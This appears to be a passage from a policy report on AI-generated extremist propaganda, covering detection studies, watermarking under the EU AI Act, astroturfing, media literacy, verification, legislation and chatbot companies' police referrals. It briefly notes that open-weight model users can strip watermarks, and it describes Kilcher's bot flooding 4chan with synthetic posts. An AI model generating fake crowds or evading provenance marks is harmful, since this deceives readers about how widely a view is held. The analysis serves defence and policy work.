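Specialists, like software, can miss machine-written propaganda. In a survey reported in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, by Stéphane Baele, Elahe Naserian and Gabriel Katz, experts attributed 87 percent of fake passages to the Islamic State. The texts came from GPT-3, which Baele and Naserian had fine-tuned with deliberately limited time and resources, according to Baele and Brace's *AI Extremism* (2024). One part of the survey used paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines, and the other used posts in the style of forums for incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships.

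The 87 percent comes from the first of two tasks, in which the experts didn't know that some texts were synthetic. In the second, the researchers warned them. According to CREST, they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

The 87 percent is less alarming than it sounds for a moderator deciding what to remove, because an expert who takes a fake Islamic State paragraph for the real thing has still recognized what kind of text it is and would be right to take it down. The second task is more relevant to detection, and its result suggests that a platform can't count on subject experts to correct a detector's mistakes. Experience with language models may be more useful than knowledge of a movement. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these users detected AI text accurately, though they were judging articles, not extremist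 posts.

The survey did part of the further research that the 2020 paper called for. It tested how believable specialists found two kinds of text. It did not include newcomers to incel forums, who presumably know far less about the forums' language than these specialists and would be easier to fool. It also does not show whether the text would be effective, since a reader can believe a post is genuine and still find it ridiculous.

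### Marking text at the source

Because neither software nor experts can reliably detect machine-written text, developers could mark text as they generate it. For *The Verification Crisis* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl asked 21 specialists to rate five responses to AI disinformation from 1 to 7. Detection tools came last, at about 3.4, and the specialists preferred provenance standards and regulation. The same researchers found less agreement when they surveyed 54 experts for *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026). Thirty percent chose government regulation as the most effective response, but 15 percent chose it as the least.

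Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marks must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for this requirement, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time.

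The watermarking duty extends to open-source systems, but extremists can get around it. Developers of copycat models can ignore it as they ignore safeguards. With an open-weight model, the software that picks each word typically adds the watermark, and whoever runs that software can remove that step. Regulators can fine a company for omitting the watermark, but they would have trouble finding an anonymous propagandist with a downloaded copy. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele summarizes the pessimists' case, which includes the point that extremists dodge watermarks on images too. A moderator therefore can't conclude from a missing watermark that a person wrote the text. Watermarks are more useful against careless users of hosted chatbots, because the developers can confirm that their chatbot produced the text and close the user's account.

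McGuffie and Newhouse also wanted providers to release simple detection tools with any publicly accessible model. Grover could already detect its own output, and OpenAI had published a detector for GPT-2. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free classifier that caught 26 percent of AI text in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. Google has come closer to the proposal by watermarking text from its Gemini app with SynthID and announcing a portal in 2025 where users could check for the mark. Such a portal can't recognize unmarked text from another company's model, so a platform that wants broader coverage still needs tools from separate companies such as GPTZero and Pangram.

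### When it matters that a machine wrote a post

If a post incites murder, it hardly matters to a moderator whether a person or a machine wrote it. The platform's rules forbid it either way, and waiting for a detector's result only leaves it online longer. Authorship matters when each post is permissible but together they mislead readers about how many people hold a view. In this practice, called astroturfing, the opinions need not be false, as Dawkins and colleagues point out, so fact-checking does not help. Authorship also matters to analysts who judge a movement's size by its posts, and to anyone hoping to talk a poster out of extremism, who needs to know that the poster is a person.

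In 2022, the software developer Yannic Kilcher created a fake crowd on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. He trained a model on three years of the board's posts and had a bot add tens of thousands of synthetic ones. Baele reports that the human users took a long time to understand why their board had suddenly become so popular. Each post was plausible on its own, but the surge in volume was conspicuous, and a platform can measure volume without evaluating how posts are written.

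Dawkins and colleagues treat a detector's result as one piece of evidence, alongside account details, posting frequency and signs that accounts are acting together. Before banning anyone, a moderator who found 20 flagged posts among a network's 1,000 would check when the accounts were created and whether they post at the same times.

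## Educating the public and sharing the work

Some machine-written propaganda will get past the developer's filters and the platform's detectors, and readers will have to deal with it themselves. McGuffie and Newhouse hoped to prepare them through education, public advocacy and better norms about sources. Several kinds of organization have to share this work, because developers don't run schools and governments can't dictate a forum's norms.

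### How worried should people be?

Anyone who runs a public campaign has to decide how much alarm to spread, and some terrorism researchers who cite the 2020 study think there is already too much. They accept that generative AI makes propaganda cheaper and faster to produce but see little evidence that it recruits more people. Radicalization is still mostly a social process, and people resist or ignore most attempts to persuade them. Extremists' synthetic posts also compete for attention with everyone else's, including posts that argue against extremism. A movement that relies on a chatbot may lose standing with its own supporters. This risk is probably greatest for jihadists, who are unlikely to accept a machine as a religious authority.

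These skeptics add that alarm diverts governments' limited counterterrorism money and attention from likelier plots to imagined AI ones. Politicians once warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and later of terrorist cyberattacks, while terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles.

As skeptics point out, nobody has shown synthetic propaganda recruiting people on a large scale, but hardly any studies could have detected it. McGuffie and Newhouse called for a trial of a wholly synthetic forum, which apparently has still not been run. The best available evidence comes from experiments on ordinary persuasion, and it suggests that conversation with AI deserves more concern than the skeptics give it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers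 at raising real donations.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Part of the gap may be because users who rarely mentioned the policy would rarely have encountered the argument.

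Neither experiment tested extremism. Joining a violent movement can mean losing your family and your freedom, risks that don't come with changing your mind about an economic policy. No ethics board would approve an experiment that tried to radicalize its participants, so researchers will probably never measure this directly.

A sensible campaign could tell people that a crowd of strangers agreeing online may be one person using software, and that a chatbot's agreement is not evidence that they are right. It would avoid telling them that AI can brainwash them.

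### Training readers

Education against misinformation can work if it lasts long enough. For *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan, Chauchard and colleagues (2025) worked with a state agency in Bihar, India, to test a four-month classroom course on health misinformation with 13,500 students in 583 villages. Students whose villages got the course became better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement was still present four months after the course ended. Although the lessons were about health, the students also became better at judging political claims, and their parents improved too.

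That is far more teaching than the media campaigns McGuffie and Newhouse had in mind. Short lessons can help when there is something definite to look for. In *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on recognizing AI-generated images with 1,200 Americans. The lessons raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points without making people distrust real photographs.

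AI-generated text has no obvious flaw like the extra fingers in some AI-generated images. In a study by Dawkins and colleagues, people did little better than guessing when shown posts from a fine-tuned model. A course on synthetic text can't honestly promise to teach people to recognize it, but it can teach them to recognize manipulation, whether a person or a model wrote the text. One method is psychological inoculation, in which people see weakened examples of a manipulative technique, such as scapegoating, before they encounter real ones. Loth and colleagues, who surveyed 54 experts on AI disinformation, argue that inoculation deserves more attention. Their questionnaire didn't include it, and no expert brought it up.

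Reaching the right people is harder than designing the lesson. A third of those experts pointed out that public-awareness tools mainly reach people who are already confident with technology. Extremism adds another difficulty, since someone who believes the government is part of a conspiracy won't trust a government course on conspiracy theories. That person might listen to a relative or a former member of the movement.

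### When doubt helps the propagandist

McGuffie and Newhouse doubted that making readers warier would make them safer, because propagandists who say that all media lie benefit from general distrust. Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later found support for that doubt in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe both false and true claims.

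The image lessons avoided this side effect, perhaps because they taught people what to look for instead of telling them to be careful. A campaign that only warns of fakes gives readers a reason to dismiss whatever they dislike. A better campaign would spend at least as much time teaching people how to confirm that something is true as it spends warning them. For extremism, this is still a guess, because these experiments recruited ordinary members of the public, not people who already believed that the media lie.

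Labels are an easier way to inform readers, but labeling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

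This makes some sense, since an argument is no worse because a machine produced it. A fake crowd is a different kind of deception, because its posts impress people by making a movement look large. If a forum labeled 500 of its 600 accounts as automated, a newcomer would learn that the movement was much smaller than it looked. Gallegos and colleagues tested single messages, so their result leaves open whether labels would work against a fake crowd.

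### Verified sources

The fourth measure is for online communities to value identified and verified sources, which depends heavily on how platforms award verification badges. Twitter once gave a blue check mark to prominent accounts whose identity it had confirmed. In November 2022 it began selling the mark to subscribers, and impersonators bought it. Within a few weeks, this undid the norm of trusting the mark, which users had taken years to learn. The European Commission fined the company, now called X, 120 million euros in December 2025, partly because it judged the paid check mark deceptive.

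Even an accurate badge shows only who is speaking, and RT, the Russian broadcaster that the 2020 study cited, has never hidden its name. Anonymity also protects people whom opponents of extremism would want to protect, including dissidents and members of violent groups who want to leave.

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in *Personhood credentials*. A trusted body would issue each person a digital credential that proves to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. The holder could still paste in synthetic text, but if the website limited each credential to one account, they could no longer pose as several people. Extremists who run their own forum would have no reason to ask for credentials, so the idea would mostly help mainstream platforms.

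### Who does what

When the 2020 study came out, companies were already cooperating against terrorist content through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its members share hashes of known propaganda. The forum also convenes working groups of companies, officials, academics and civil society groups, one of which reported on AI in 2025. The forum's scope is close to that of the partnership McGuffie and Newhouse described, but membership is voluntary, and a company that advertises its lack of moderation is unlikely to apply.

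Tech Against Terrorism works with small platforms that have no counterterrorism staff. It advises them on policy and alerts them when it finds terrorist material on their sites. This matters for synthetic text because propagandists removed from a large platform will often try a smaller one.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on accounts the company has banned, notes that people running harmful campaigns usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models at different stages. OpenAI says it publishes its findings because no single company can see the whole of such a campaign.

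Governments can pay for tests that companies might prefer not to commission. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, funded the chatbot study by Dukić and colleagues through its Challenge Fund. But the researchers could only recommend changes. They want the UK government to create a legal basis for mandatory independent audits.

### Laws on chatbots and terrorist use of AI

Dukić and colleagues explain that Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 deals mainly with services on which users post content for one another. A chatbot inside a social network may fall under the network's duties, but in July 2026 standalone chatbots were in many cases still outside the Act. The government had declined to support amendments giving chatbot companies specific duties to assess and reduce risks, and was instead looking to bring chatbots into the Act. In a House of Commons Library briefing that October, *The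 Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) still described the Act as applying to services where users post and share content, and expected it to be fully in force only by mid-2027.

X now sends quarterly reports to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag, and Ofcom (2026) announced in October that it had received the first. A standalone chatbot could give a user the same kind of content in private, and its developer would not have to send Ofcom similar reports. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of British adults use them too, and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

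The U.S. House of Representatives passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act in November 2025. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist groups use generative AI. To become law, it must also pass the Senate before the current Congress ends in January 2027. It would not restrict anyone, but its assessments might supply the evidence that skeptics say is missing.

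Experts on AI disinformation don't agree on whether law should come first. In the survey by Loth and colleagues, regulation received 30 percent of the votes for the most effective of five responses and 15 percent of the votes for the least effective. Random voting would have given each response 20 percent of both, so regulation did better than chance on both counts. Media literacy divided the experts more sharply, with 26 percent calling it the most effective response and 24 percent the least.

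Most of the experts thought every option had some value, with between 63 and 74 percent rating each one at least 5 on a separate scale from 1 to 7. The survey did not ask about extremism, so it has clear limits as a guide to it. Only about 12 percent of those invited replied, none of them based in Africa or Latin America, and the answers are opinions about what would work.

### When should a company call the police?

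A developer that monitors conversations will sometimes read one that sounds like preparation for an attack. It can close the account only, or also tell the police. Months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for furthering violent activities but did not tell the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

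A few days later, OpenAI explained its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which, Futurism observed, did not mention Tumbler Ridge. Automated systems flag conversations for trained staff, who read them in context and investigate the most serious cases further. Staff notify the police when they find an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The criteria are flexible because a user may never state the target, method and time of an attack. OpenAI still tells only the user about most bans, including those for violence.

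The argument for reporting users who plan violence is that the developer may be the only one who knows about the plan. A ban alone leaves the person free to continue with another chatbot. If the person then attacks, staff who were worried enough to ban them will struggle to explain to the victims' families why they told nobody.

But attackers are rare. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. A system that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the others will still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags will be harmless. Human reviewers can remove many of these false alarms, but they see only the text, and novelists and people with intrusive thoughts can write alarming things. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Fear of a visit may also drive people to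 use an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody would notice a real plan or suggest that they get help. In some countries, the police would be as interested in reports about dissidents as in reports about terrorists.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline. That is over two a day, which could mean OpenAI has become properly cautious or now reports too readily. Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To be useful, the report would have to show how many cases staff reviewed and how often the police found a real threat.

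Anthropic has released less. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) counts two conversations that the company voluntarily reported to police within six weeks, one of them with a user who allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for making either report.

Dukić and colleagues want legislation to set narrow thresholds for when companies must or may report a user, limit the data they hand over, and require outside oversight. They would borrow from the rules that let doctors break confidentiality over a serious danger, without treating AI companies as doctors. Legislation seems better than leaving the decision to each firm, but lawmakers would have to word it carefully, because a company that is fined for every missed attacker but not for false alarms will report almost everyone.

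A legal duty to report can produce a large number of reports. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Reviewers can usually recognize that material, but judging whether an angry user means to kill someone is much harder. A similar number of reports about angry users would make the few that mattered hard to find.

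None of this does much about propaganda. Someone who generates a thousand posts blaming migrants for crime but never threatens anybody poses no imminent risk that a company could report. Developers can still ban that user and warn other companies.

### Did advocacy reach the public?

The comparison with facial recognition must have looked promising in September 2020. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2019, after pressure from civil liberties groups. In June 2020, amid protests over police violence, IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon suspended sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until a federal law governed the technology.

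Those campaigns had advantages that a campaign against synthetic propaganda lacks. The buyers were public agencies, so a city council could forbid the purchase, but no council can vote to stop an anonymous propagandist from using a downloaded model. The victims could also be identified, such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match. A person who drifts into extremism after reading synthetic posts will probably never know that a model wrote them.

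Advocacy about AI eventually reached a mass audience, but mostly over the safety of chatbot users. In September 2025, parents whose children had died after long exchanges with chatbots testified before the US Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. The next month, California enacted a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Extremist misuse has had no campaign of similar reach. Work on it still circulates mainly among researchers, officials and company safety teams, roughly the audience McGuffie and Newhouse feared it would be limited to.

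Companies have taken up part of the educational work, at least in their stated policies. OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda lists education and AI literacy among its priorities, alongside youth safety and deepfakes, but has no separate heading for extremism.

The parents' campaign may still help against radicalization. Dukić and colleagues regard radicalization as one of several harms that can result from long conversations with a chatbot built to please. Training a companion chatbot to stop agreeing with a suicidal teenager is much the same problem as training it to stop agreeing with a conspiracy theorist, and far more voters are asking for the former.
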